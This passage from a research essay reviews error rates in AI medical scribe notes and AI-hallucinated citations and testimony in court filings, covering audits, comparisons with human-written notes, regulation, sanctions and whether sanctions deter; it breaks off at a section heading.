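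The only error in Anderson and colleagues' study that the clinicians rated as carrying a risk of death made an urgent treatment plan sound tentative. The doctor planned to admit a patient with pneumonia and sepsis to hospital immediately and give 4.5 g of the antibiotic piperacillin-tazobactam. The free scribe wrote that admission would be considered and that antibiotics would start only if infection was confirmed, and it omitted the drug's name and dose. Cautious plans are common in notes, so the sentence would not look strange to anyone who had not heard the conversation.

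Some notes recorded advice that nobody gave. When a clinician asked whether a previous doctor had discussed the risks of aspirin, Scribe C wrote that the patient had received this advice during the consultation. A later reader would take this as evidence that someone had warned the patient. If Jose Saucedo's account is right, the consent statement in the Sharp HealthCare lawsuit is the same type of error, because it also records a conversation that every properly run visit should include.

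Eleven findings concern a thumb splint that a clinician proposed and then withdrew. They all come from one consultation and amount to about two separate mistakes, so they show that the error can happen but not how often. The scribes treated the first version of a decision as the final one. This differs from inventing a treatment, since the clinician had mentioned the splint, and from missing a "not" in a simple sentence. The error is instructive because two different products made it and it fits none of the published categories. Some of the notes also contradicted themselves, with a splint applied in one section and a different plan in another.

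Scribe A had its own problem of leaving out the diagnosis. A clinician told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note listed the advice for gastroenteritis without naming the illness or giving any other impression. The same omission occurred in 22 consultations and under both of Scribe A's templates, so the cause is probably how the product structures its notes. Anderson and colleagues also found that in several cases their scribes failed to write a coherent assessment, even though the clinician had stated the suspected diagnosis and the reasoning aloud.

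### Why published error rates disagree

Biro found errors in 31 of 44 draft notes (70%), more than twice the share in the later audit. Anderson and colleagues report that 26.3% of key clinical details were missing or wrong. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) report the lowest figure in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, with hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written notes.

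That study is the largest manual check of its kind. It had ties to Tortus AI, a company that makes an AI scribe. A language model wrote 450 notes from transcripts in the same UK collection that Fox and colleagues later used. Fifty doctors reviewed the notes, with two assigned to each one. They compared it with its transcript sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. The reviewers marked 191 of the 12,999 note sentences as hallucinations, and judged 84 of these serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. They also marked 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences as relevant information that the notes had left out.

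An error rate per sentence sounds much lower than a rate per note. The average note had about 29 sentences, so 1.47% works out to roughly two hallucinated sentences for every five notes. Omissions averaged nearly four sentences per note. These rates also combine results from 18 versions of the software, some of which worked badly. One version, which extracted a list of facts from the transcript before writing the note, produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes, more than a quarter of the total, and Asgari and colleagues abandoned it.

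A rewritten prompt told the model to leave out any section the transcript had no information for, and to give a problem's status as "unknown" if nobody had mentioned it. Serious hallucinations then fell from four to one across 25 notes, and serious omissions fell from 24 to 10. These numbers are small, and the prompt changed in several other ways, such as telling the model to include important negative findings and always list drug allergies. Still, the result fits the idea that a model invents less when it has a truthful way to handle missing information.

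| Study | What the scribes worked from | Who looked for errors | Result | Omissions as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | 142 mock or scripted consultations | AI models told to reject doubtful candidates | 31.3% of notes had an error | 23.1% |
| Biro | 11 scripts based on real visits | Residents who had just read the scripts aloud | 70% of notes had an error | 83% and 54% for the two products |
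| Anderson and colleagues | 14 simulated visits | Graders with a checklist of key details | 26.3% of key details missing or wrong | 76.3% |
| Asgari and colleagues | Mock UK consultations | Two doctors per note, sentence by sentence | 1.47% of note sentences hallucinated | Counted separately, as 3.45% of transcript sentences |

Part of the spread between these studies comes from differences in the products and consultations they tested. In the study by Anderson and colleagues, the free scribe missed or got wrong 46.1% of the key details, compared with 16.7% to 23.3% for the four commercial ones. Only about a third of the details were recorded correctly by all five products. Even so, error rates may depend less on the scribe than on the standard used to judge the notes.

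Fox and colleagues tested this directly by having Claude Opus 5 re-review all 1,295 candidate errors found in 115 of their notes. They changed only the instruction and kept the model, notes, transcripts and settings the same. Under the original instruction, the reviewer was to reject any candidate that was a normal documentation convention, a justified inference or clinically immaterial, and to reject when in doubt. Under the new one, the reviewer had to judge whether a reasonable reviewer would want the point corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

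| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates verified | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 alone, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 alone, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models with GPT-5.4 as tiebreaker, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 alone, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Under the lenient instruction, Claude kept every candidate finding that the strict panel had kept and added 889 more, often about layout. The lenient reviewer accepted 88.5% of the complaints that text was under the wrong heading, compared with 4.3% for strict reviewers. Swapping one strict reviewer for another nearly doubled the share of notes with an error, from 27.8% to 54.8%, so the headline figure of 31.3% depends heavily on the stricter of the two models. Adding the second model and the tiebreaker made almost no difference.

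The strict count (28%) is more useful for deciding whether a note could harm a patient, and the lenient count (97%) for deciding whether a clinician needs to edit it, but neither is the true rate. On the rejected candidates they saw, the two clinicians who checked the findings were closer to the lenient standard. In one of these, the patient's rash faded under pressure, but the note turned general advice about meningitis into an observed rash that did not fade, which is a warning sign of the disease.

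Fox and colleagues cite a preprint from a scribe company that compared two ways of reviewing the same AI notes. An automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the notes, while clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2%.

The standard also affects which errors seem most common. Most errors in the earlier audits were omissions, but fewer than a quarter were in the 2026 audit. The drop doesn't show that scribes omit less, because the strict panel upheld only 6.1% of the 1,284 omissions the models proposed, against 24.6% of the proposed fabrications. A reviewer can check the transcript for a drug that appears in the note, but calling something an omission requires judging that it belonged there, and a reviewer told to reject can nearly always defend leaving it out. The panel also counted a fact as recorded if it appeared anywhere in the note. This was the reason for 10 of 40 rejected omissions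 that the team re-examined, though a doctor who reads only the medication list would miss an allergy mentioned in the history.

Biro's residents were much better placed to notice gaps because they had read the whole conversation aloud shortly before reviewing the note. A checklist like the one Anderson and colleagues used also works well for finding missing items, but less well for finding extra ones. When Warren-Miell checked findings for the 2026 audit, the median item took two minutes. The slowest, a diagnosis missing from the note, took almost 14 because it required searching the entire transcript.

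The disagreement about omissions nearly disappears if one counts the notes that contain them instead of counting individual errors. Fox and colleagues found a verified omission in 15.4% of the notes they studied, and physicians in a pilot at one health system reported accidental omissions in 18% of their own AI drafts. The two studies used different methods, so the similarity could be partly luck.

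### Comparison with notes written by people

An error rate for AI notes is hard to interpret without one for the notes they replace. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes the largest direct comparison, led by Ashok Reddy of the University of Washington and the Veterans Affairs hospital system in Seattle. Eleven AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of the same five primary care visits. Thirty raters scored the notes for accuracy, thoroughness, organisation and other qualities without knowing which were written by AI. The clinicians' notes scored higher in all five cases.

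The recordings were harder to make out than those in most audits. According to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, two visits included accented speech, one recording was noisy, and both speakers wore masks in one. epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026) puts the largest gap at 23 points on a 50-point scale. That gap came from a noisy conversation about back pain, for which the clinicians averaged 43.8 and the AI scribes 20.3, according to a news report that Awesome Capital (2026) reposted. Part of the AI's disadvantage may therefore come from errors in speech recognition. The clinicians also had an advantage they would lack at work, because writing the note was their only task and they could work from a recording.

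The raters used a version of the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument, a set of five-point scales. Such scores depend heavily on the rater. Fox and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which two people scored each of 220 emergency department notes with the original instrument, and their scores had a correlation of only 0.07. Reddy's study had six raters per case, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A high score also doesn't rule out errors. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025) rated the notes from all six scribes they tested as good to excellent but still found persistent omissions.

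*Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025), a study from Suki AI, which sells an AI scribe, reached a result more favourable to AI. It used 97 recordings of real outpatient visits from Suki's own database, after excluding recordings too poor to transcribe. For each visit, Suki's software wrote one note and a specialist physician wrote another from the same audio and transcript. Two reviewers from the same specialty then compared the notes without knowing which was which. They reported hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes. Average quality scores were almost equal, at 4.20 out of 5 for the AI and 4.25 for the physicians, and more reviewers preferred the AI note (47%) than the physician's (39%).

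Reviewers marked invented content in a fifth of the physicians' notes, but that figure may be too high. They had only a yes-or-no question about whether any inaccuracy was due to invented content, and some may have ticked "present" for a reasonable inference. If so, the 31% for AI notes is too high as well. The difference of 11 percentage points is more trustworthy than either figure, because the same reviewers applied the same standard to both sets of notes without knowing their origin. Reviewers found the AI notes more thorough and better organised, and chose them more often even though they found more false content in them.

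Clinicians' notes can also contain many errors. The two public collections behind most of the 2026 audit include reference notes written by clinicians, which researchers commonly treat as the correct answer when they score AI notes. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, compared 53 of the British notes and 45 of the American ones with their transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the average was 10.7 for the British notes and 7.1 for the American ones.

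More than half of the discrepancies in the British notes were missing facts. Others were plain errors or cases of hardening. In one example of hardening, the clinician said "i think you've got a little contusion", and the note gave a definite diagnosis. Hardening is therefore common in medical writing, not just in notes drafted by AI scribes.

These averages don't show that people make more errors than AI scribes. The comparison measured whether facts in the transcript survived into the note, and a clinician writing a good short note leaves many of them out on purpose. The clinicians' notes also didn't go through the strict panel that removed nine in ten of the candidate errors in the AI notes, and Fox and colleagues state that their audit cannot show whether a scribe's note is worse than the one it replaces. Asgari and colleagues cite an estimate that human notes have at least one error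 and four omissions on average. Their own AI notes averaged nearly four omitted sentences, so the two may be fairly close on omissions, although an omission is not quite the same unit as an omitted sentence.

The blinded comparisons suggest that current AI scribes insert more false content than a careful clinician working from a recording. But none of these comparisons had clinicians write notes at the end of a busy clinic, which is the work AI scribes usually replace.

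### Errors that reached patients' records

Audits of drafts don't show whether such errors reach the record, but some do. In August 2026 Healthwatch England, the official watchdog for patients, published a warning based on cases it had collected. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes several of these cases.

One scribe dropped the first word of the test result "null demyelination", and the patient was told they had demyelination, a form of nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis. Another scribe replaced a prescribed drug with one that had a similar name. A third recorded that a doctor had told the patient to continue taking Prozac, an antidepressant the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. "Continue" followed by a drug name is one of the most common lines in a treatment plan. Another summary left out a consultant's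 instruction that the patient should ask for a repeat prescription of migraine medication.

The cases closely resemble what the audits found in simulated consultations, which is some evidence that the simulations are realistic. The cases can't be used to estimate how common the errors are. Stanciuc reports that patients were often the ones who noticed the errors, so the collection favours errors that a patient can recognise. Most people know whether they take Prozac, but far fewer would notice a normal finding recorded for a part of the examination that never happened, even if they read the note.

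### How regulators classify scribes

Health services in England use 27 different scribes, and none of them counts as a medical device. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates drugs and devices in the UK, issued guidance on them in the summer of 2026. According to Fox and colleagues, the guidance means that a scribe that summarises a consultation is not a medical device in Great Britain, because a clinician reviews the summary. Scribes therefore reach clinics without the safety and effectiveness testing that a device would need. The MHRA's reasoning assumes that clinicians catch the errors, but none of the audits above measured whether they do.

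Australia's regulator looks instead at what the software adds. Its medical device rules cover a scribe that produces a diagnosis or recommendation the clinician did not state, but not one that only transcribes the conversation.

The United States has not settled the question. In July 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal policy for Congress, reported that few independent studies had evaluated the accuracy of AI note-taking tools. It concluded that policymakers needed to know more about how well the tools perform before they could set the right level of oversight. In August the Food and Drug Administration published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices and invited comments until 19 October.

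NHS England's guidance requires organisations that buy AI scribes to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions and to keep auditing their own records, but it does not set a standard method for calculating the rate. For the 115 notes that Fox and colleagues reviewed twice, a supplier could cite evidence that either 28% or 97% contained an error.

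## False authorities and false facts in court filings: kinds, counts and sanctions

Most of the evidence about errors in court filings comes from decisions in which a judge noticed a false statement and wrote about it, because there is no audit of filings comparable to the studies of clinical notes, which check every note in a sample. Damien Charlotin's database contained 2,334 such decisions by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Charlotin started it in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were really a problem in court. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction.

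### What counts as a case

Each entry is a decision in which a court or tribunal discusses AI use, proven or not, in more than a passing remark. The judge must also have found, or at least implied, that someone relied on hallucinated material, so an opponent's accusation is not enough. Charlotin makes a few exceptions for decisions where people alleged AI use but nobody confirmed it, and calls this a judgement call. One is a Scottish employment tribunal's ruling that contained two false quotations, which the tribunal corrected while denying that AI was the cause.

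The database leaves out false citations that nobody connects with AI, and it doesn't track accurate AI-drafted filings. It counts decisions rather than errors, so a brief with 16 false quotations adds one entry, the same as a brief with one. A single case can also appear more than once, as *Russell v. Mells*, a Florida appeal, does with two entries. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get, so the totals are a poor way to compare countries.

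*Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026), written for the Maryland State Bar Association, reports that the database contained 1,240 US cases on 27 July 2026. Only 48 of them were from 2023 and 2024.

| | 2025 | 2026, to 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| US cases | 524 | 668 |
| Involving people representing themselves | 308 | 405 |
| Involving lawyers | 208 | 256 |
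| Involving judges | 4 | 4 |
| Involving expert witnesses | 4 | 2 |
| Cases with a monetary sanction | 97 | 58 |
| Cases with a disciplinary referral | 59 | 21 |

People representing themselves, known in American courts as pro se litigants, account for about 60% of the cases in both years, although news coverage concentrates on lawyers. These litigants have no law degree and often no subscription to a legal database.

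### Which errors courts report

Two runs of 50 consecutive entries in Charlotin's database, from early December 2025 and mid-to-late January 2026, give a rough breakdown by kind of error. Charlotin recorded something fabricated, usually a case, in 88 of the 100 entries, a misrepresented authority or document in 38, and a false quotation in 34. These counts overlap because many filings contained several kinds of error. Four filings relied on a decision that had since lost its force, which the database labels "Outdated Advice". Eleven entries had no error labelled as fabricated, only false quotations, misrepresentations or outdated law.

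Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) likewise found that fabricated citations were the most common kind of hallucination up to mid-December 2025, followed by misrepresented precedents and false quotations.

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) divides the errors more finely. A separate class covers citations whose name and number belong to different cases. For example, a lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a Westlaw number that leads to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, a New York decision. Another class covers citations that give the correct case but the wrong page, which can leave a reader searching a 60-page opinion for one sentence.

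All of these shares cover only the errors that courts noticed. Courts notice invented cases more easily than misstated holdings, which come to light only when someone reads the cited decision, so misstated holdings are probably a larger share of the errors in filings than of the errors in the database. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, the judge warned the plaintiff without establishing whether the brief contained any hallucination. Charlotin then ran the brief through PelAIkan, a reference checker he developed, which flagged at least two hallucinations and several misrepresentations. These flags are not court findings, and Charlotin promotes PelAIkan on the same page, but the case illustrates how a judge can suspect a brief and still leave most of its errors unrecorded.

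### Why the database gives no error rate

Nobody can calculate what share of AI-assisted filings contain a false statement, because the total number of AI-assisted filings is unknown. Most filers don't disclose their use of AI, and most courts don't ask about it.

The closest available figure covers only one group of filings. *The New Pro Se* (2026) examined about 2.8 million federal civil filings, then checked self-represented complaints in two categories, civil rights and "other statutory" cases, for stylistic signs of AI drafting. It set its threshold using complaints written before generative AI was widely available. By that measure, AI helped write a net 13.9% of the later complaints that did not use a standard court form. The figure depends on how well writing style reveals AI use, excludes everything lawyers write, and doesn't show how many of the flagged complaints contained anything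 false, so dividing Charlotin's count by it would not give a meaningful rate.

The number of false filings is also unknown. An error enters the database only if someone spots it, the judge discusses it in a written decision, and Charlotin or one of his contributors finds that decision. Cases that settle early may never produce such a decision. A false quotation that states the law correctly, like several in *Fletcher*, can easily go unnoticed.

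Charlotin doubts that the problem is serious, and told Robert that there weren't "that many cases, all things considered". He may well be right about invented cases, because courts handle a vast number of filings and invented cases are fairly easy to expose. His data can't settle the question for false quotations and misstated holdings, because the more convincing ones are less likely to appear in it.

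### Which lawyers submit them

The Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, used the database to identify the lawyers and firms responsible. Pfefferkorn downloaded it on 9 October 2025, kept the US entries involving lawyers, federal defenders or paralegals, and removed two mislabelled cases and a duplicate. That left 114 cases, decided between June 2023 and October 2025. Pfefferkorn read the orders to identify the lawyers, checked the court docket when an order did not name them, and took the size of each firm mainly from its website. Some of the sizes are guesses, as when Pfefferkorn counted a lawyer with no website and a firm called "Law Office of Jane Smith" as working alone.

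Some cases involved more than one firm, so there were 129 firms and government offices. Sixty-five were lawyers practising alone and 51 were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers, together 90% of the total. Only 11 firms had more than 25 lawyers, though two of those, K&L Gates and Morgan & Morgan, had over a thousand. The plaintiff's side was responsible in 64 cases and the defendant's in 35, and the other 15 were matters such as bankruptcy and probate. The AI tool was identified in only 34 cases, including ChatGPT in 18 and a Westlaw tool in six.

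Pfefferkorn describes the American legal profession as "dominated by small and solo practices", so small firms would make up most of the list even if firms of every size made such errors at the same rate. The 90% figure therefore doesn't show that small firms are more careless. Comparing the risks would require the number of AI-assisted filings from firms of each size, which, as noted above, is missing. The sample also predates most of the cases now in the database and excludes lawyers whose errors nobody caught. The safest conclusion is that lawyers whom courts have caught with AI errors usually work in small practices.

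### The murder appeal with invented witnesses

Most of the false statements described so far concern the law, but those in a New Mexico murder appeal concerned what people had said at the trial. Oscar Renee Sandoval was serving a life sentence after a jury convicted him of murdering the mother of his children. His lawyer on appeal, Stephen Aarons, used ChatGPT to prepare the main brief. Aarons had given ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary", according to Scarcella's Reuters report, *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal* (2026).

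The brief contained testimony from four witnesses who did not exist. Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026) gives their names from the court's order: Officer Michelle Amarillo, Officer Sanchez, Manal Al-Jibury and Teresa Marquez. The brief also attributed false testimony to three people whom the court did not list as invented. According to the brief, Danny Stanton testified that the defendant threatened him, which was damaging to the defendant, on whose behalf the brief was filed. Linda Stanton supposedly described threats against her husband, and Mariah Chavez the shooter's clothing and appearance. The brief also misrepresented two of the court's own decisions, *State v. Lopez* and *State v. Manus*.

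A citation lookup would catch none of this, because it takes the name, volume and page of a case and searches for a matching decision. *Lopez* and *Manus* are real and would have passed. A brief cites trial testimony by a page or time in the transcript, which a database of published decisions doesn't hold. Someone could confirm in Westlaw that every case cited in the brief is genuine and still send the judges a false account of the trial.

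Searching the transcript for "Amarillo" or "Al-Jibury" should have exposed an invented witness, although a computer-generated transcript may misspell names. A search might find Danny Stanton's name, so only reading his testimony would reveal that the testimony attributed to him was false. A statement of facts consists largely of sentences such as "the witness testified that the shooter wore dark pants", so the wording would not prompt anyone to read the testimony.

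On 9 September 2026 the New Mexico Supreme Court held Aarons in contempt and fined him $5,000. It referred him to the state's disciplinary board, barred him from appearing before it in the meantime and struck all the briefs in the appeal. Sandoval's appeal had to begin again with a public defender. Aarons admitted that he had not checked the brief or told his client about the false material. He told Reuters that it was "an honest mistake".

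Other courts have found less dramatic errors about the facts or documents of a case. Five of the 100 entries from December and January involve false or misrepresented exhibits or submissions. In one, *Tolbert v. State*, a Georgia lawyer's filing included two false quotations from such documents. The category may be incomplete, because the entry for *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority* lists only errors about case law, although the judge also condemned "demonstrably false factual claims" in the order.

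### Contracts, expert reports and police documents

An opposing party gains by exposing errors in a brief, and a judge must decide what to believe. Other legal documents often have no opponent or judge to check them, so more of their errors might survive, but there is hardly any evidence either way.

Expert reports are the best documented, but Langham's figures include only six US cases involving experts in about a year and a half. The opposing side usually hires its own expert and can question the first one, so errors in expert reports probably come to light more often than errors in documents that never reach a court.

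The one detailed example involving a police document comes from an English case of grievous bodily harm, which Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) summarises from the Guardian's account. The investigating officer uploaded a transcript of interviews with the mother to Microsoft's Copilot and asked for a victim personal statement (VPS), which tells the court how a crime has affected someone. The prompt asked for "the most tear-jerking VPS" and for the highest possible sentence. The Court of Appeal left the offender's four-year sentence in place but said no officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way. According to the Guardian, the police force removed the officer from frontline duty.

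That case is better evidence of misuse than of drafting error, because the officer asked for exaggeration. It came to light because the offender challenged the sentence. An ordinary incident report in a case that ends in a guilty plea would be much less likely to face such scrutiny. The same Bureau of Investigative Journalism search of published judgments found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, some involving AI-generated witness statements.

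No one seems to have published a count or audit of false statements in AI-drafted contracts. They are also harder to define than false statements in a brief. A brief cites cases that anyone can look up, but a contract clause is based on whatever the parties agreed, possibly in a phone call. If an AI draft adds a standard 30-day notice period that nobody discussed, both sides may sign it, and the error will matter only if someone later tries to give notice. Even then, a court would probably treat the case as a dispute over the contract's meaning, and it would not be added to a database of AI hallucinations.

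### How courts punish false filings

Most fines are modest. Of the 97 monetary sanctions Langham counted for 2025, 37 were between $1,000 and $5,000, ten were under $100, and four were over $50,000. Larger sums often include the other side's legal fees. In *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026), the Sixth Circuit fined two lawyers $15,000 each over false citations in their briefs and ordered them to pay the other side's legal fees for the appeal.

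The penalties in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal case in Oregon, were much heavier. In December 2025 the court imposed a $15,500 sanction, struck the briefs, ordered payment of costs and dismissed the claims with prejudice, so the client cannot bring them again. Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company, puts the total at $110,204.38, including a second order from March 2026. The judge objected especially to the attempted correction, which removed the fake cases but kept the statements of law they supposedly supported. The court called this a cover-up. Readers can mistake a rule without a citation for one too well settled to need a citation, so deleting the fake cases made it harder to see that the brief had no authority for its claims.

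Judges often give more weight to what lawyers do after false statements are discovered than to the statements themselves. In *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority*, which ended in sanctions of $59,500, the judge wrote that the most serious misconduct came after the lawyers had time to find and disclose the errors. The New York case *LeTennier* involved 23 fake citations and a $5,000 sanction. According to NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, counsel told the judges that 90% of the citations were accurate, and had kept citing fake cases after learning of the problem. The Fifth Circuit wrote in *Fletcher* that Hersh would probably have received a lesser sanction if she had been more forthcoming. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit fined the lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practice before the court for six months. It added that the sanctions might have been lighter if their motion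 to correct the brief had included an apology and an admission that they had used AI.

Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a magistrate judge in a Delaware case found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but issued $3,000 sanctions against only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors.

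The size of a fine is a poor guide to how serious the false statement was. Aarons paid $5,000 for a brief with invented witnesses in a murder appeal, the same amount as the sanction for fake citations in *LeTennier*. The database lists two fabricated cases in *Hodges v. Meridian Waste*, where a Florida court ordered a lawyer to pay $7,000 in costs and speak to bar associations or law students about the experience.

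Sanctions that end the case fall on the client. The Oregon Supreme Court dismissed the petition in *Aldridge v. Tussing* after the parties' supporting documents cited nonexistent cases and fabricated quotations. In *Moore v. City of Del City*, the Tenth Circuit ruled against a self-represented woman and said it would, in the alternative, dismiss her appeal as a sanction. People who write their own filings at least made the error themselves, but a client whose lawyer made it can lose a claim over a document they may never have read, and may then have to sue the lawyer to recover anything.

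Professional discipline can harm a lawyer far more than a fine. In a 2023 Colorado case, *People v. Crabill*, a lawyer discovered before a hearing that he had cited fake cases, didn't tell the court and falsely blamed an intern. He was suspended for a year and a day and had to serve 90 days of it. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a court that ordered a lawyer to pay more than $55,000 in fees, then recommended that the Alabama State Bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise. A judge may also remove the lawyer from the case. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* covers a Californian lawyer who was barred from representing the plaintiffs in a Massachusetts insurance dispute and had to pay up to $10,000 in costs, after fictitious citations appeared in three filings.

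Many courts impose no penalty. About 30 of the 100 entries from December and January record only a warning. In *Massetti v. Greenspring Capital Management*, the court recommended against sanctions because the plaintiff had no lawyer, had tried to correct the errors and had dropped the case. Judges can also disagree about whether to impose sanctions. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeal in which the majority declined to sanction a creditor's lawyer for false citations. Judge Hamilton dissented and would have imposed sanctions like those in the court's other recent AI cases.

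Courts have shown some of the same leniency to government lawyers. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the court found that the federal prosecutor Rudy Renfer had knowingly submitted a brief with fabricated quotations and misstated holdings, and had not been candid about it. The judge wrote that serious sanctions would ordinarily be justified, but limited the penalty to a public reprimand because Renfer had already suffered professional consequences.

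### Whether sanctions deter

Several judges have concluded that mild sanctions don't work. Liu and colleagues quote a 2025 Indiana ruling in *HoosierVac* that found "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct". The figures seem to support this. US cases rose from 37 in 2024 to 524 in 2025, then to 668 in less than seven months of 2026, while courts imposed some of their heaviest penalties.

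But the use of AI was rising over the same period. The State Bar of Texas found that the share of Texas attorneys who used it doubled in two years. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, mostly law students, used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. *The New Pro Se* found that the share of federal civil plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.33% before generative AI to 16.94% after it. Suppose the number of AI-assisted filings doubles in a year and fear of sanctions cuts the share containing a false citation by a third. Courts would still receive a third more filings with false citations (2 × 2/3 = 1.33), even though the sanctions were working.

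Detection has probably improved too. Judges and opposing lawyers are now suspicious of strange citations that they would have taken for typos in 2022. Charlotin also began collecting cases only in 2025, so the data for the early years may be less complete.

The count began to fall during 2026. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. The last figure covers less than two months and will grow as people report more decisions, and the third-quarter figure may also grow a little. Even so, a falling count while AI use rises is what one would expect if sanctions had started to work.

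The decline would also be expected if the tools had improved, which is Charlotin's main explanation. Liu and colleagues found less reason for optimism when they gave 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked the more than 8,000 citations produced. The share of citations that were nonexistent or had the wrong case name fell from around 25% with early models to 1.23% with a 2024 version of GPT-4o, but rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. Newer models also put more citations in each document and chose less famous cases, which are harder to check. But GPT-5.1 dates from late 2025, so the experiment can't show whether the models people used in 2026 are better. The decline might also be partly due to filings that would once have cited nonexistent cases now misquoting real ones and escaping notice.

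It is also unclear whether the average penalty has become harsher. Courts imposed a monetary sanction in 19% of the 2025 cases but 9% of those from the first seven months of 2026, and the share with a disciplinary referral fell from 11% to 3%. Changes in the mix of filers explain almost none of this decline. Some of it is due to delay, since an order for a lawyer to explain a citation can enter the database months before any fine.

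Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves gives a rough test of whether sanctions deter lawyers. Lawyers can lose their licence, and according to AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle*, the Fifth Circuit noted in *Fletcher* that news stories and training courses have left them little excuse for ignorance. Self-represented people have fewer warnings, and the complaints that *The New Pro Se* flagged as AI-drafted came disproportionately from first-time filers. If sanctions strongly deterred lawyers, their share of cases should have dropped, but it fell only slightly, from 40% in 2025 to 38% in 2026. This is weak evidence against a large effect, because lawyers may have taken up AI faster than everyone else, offsetting a real improvement.

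Repeat offenders don't show whether sanctions deter false filings either. Pfefferkorn found five lawyers with more than one case in the sample. One had four, but courts called them all out within 30 days, so he may have filed all four documents before any judge objected to the first. A better test would check random samples of filings from before and after a well-publicised sanction, in the court that imposed it and in similar courts elsewhere. Its count wouldn't depend on what judges happened to notice. No such study seems to exist.

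## Why readers pass over errors in routine text

Well before AI scribes arrived, emergency doctors were signing notes that listed examinations nobody saw them perform. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019), observers followed nine resident physicians through 180 patient visits in two American teaching hospitals. The observers ticked off each step of the examination on a checklist while recorders captured the conversation. The team told the residents it was studying how they used their time, so they would not change their behaviour to match their notes.

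In the review of systems, the residents documented a median of 14 body systems per patient, but the audio supported a median of only five. The audio confirmed 38.5% of all the systems documented. Much of the gap came from one stock sentence stating that all other systems were negative. It appeared in 97 of 177 notes, and Berdahl and colleagues counted it as a claim to have covered all 14 systems. Without that sentence, the confirmed share rises to 54.2%. For the physical examination, the observers confirmed 53.2% of the entries that described something they could have seen, such as listening to the lungs with a stethoscope.

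The unconfirmed examinations were mostly of body parts that had little to do with the visit:

| Reason for visit | Ear, nose and throat examination unconfirmed | Heart and lung examination unconfirmed | Abdominal or genitourinary examination unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear, nose or throat problem | 0 of 8 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 5 |
| Chest pain or shortness of breath | 22 of 26 | 4 of 38 | 13 of 39 |
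| Abdominal or genitourinary problem | 27 of 33 | 8 of 45 | 3 of 55 |

A doctor treating stomach pain will read the line about the abdomen, which was nearly always true. The doctor has little reason to read the line about the throat, which was usually written without an observed examination. This makes the false lines less dangerous, but it also means hardly anyone will discover them.

Most of the observers were undergraduates, who may have missed steps that a physician would have noticed. All the residents came from one training programme, and three other residents withdrew their data when they learned the study's real purpose. Human scribes had helped with about half of the notes, but observers confirmed almost the same share of examination entries in visits with a scribe (53.6%) as in visits without one (52.8%).

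In *How accurate is the medical record?* (2020), Weiner, Wang and colleagues sent actors posing as patients to 36 physicians in the US Veterans Affairs system, secretly recorded the visits, and compared the 105 resulting notes with the audio. The physicians had charted 181 findings that never took place and left out 455 that did. Ninety per cent of the notes contained at least one error. The notes justified billing 40 visits at level 4, a high rate, while the audio justified only 23, so a fuller note could also be worth more money. In an older survey summarised in PSNet's *Questionable hospital chart documentation practices by physicians* (2011), more than half of the physicians had engaged in practices such as recording information they had not personally obtained.

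### Copied notes and unread sections

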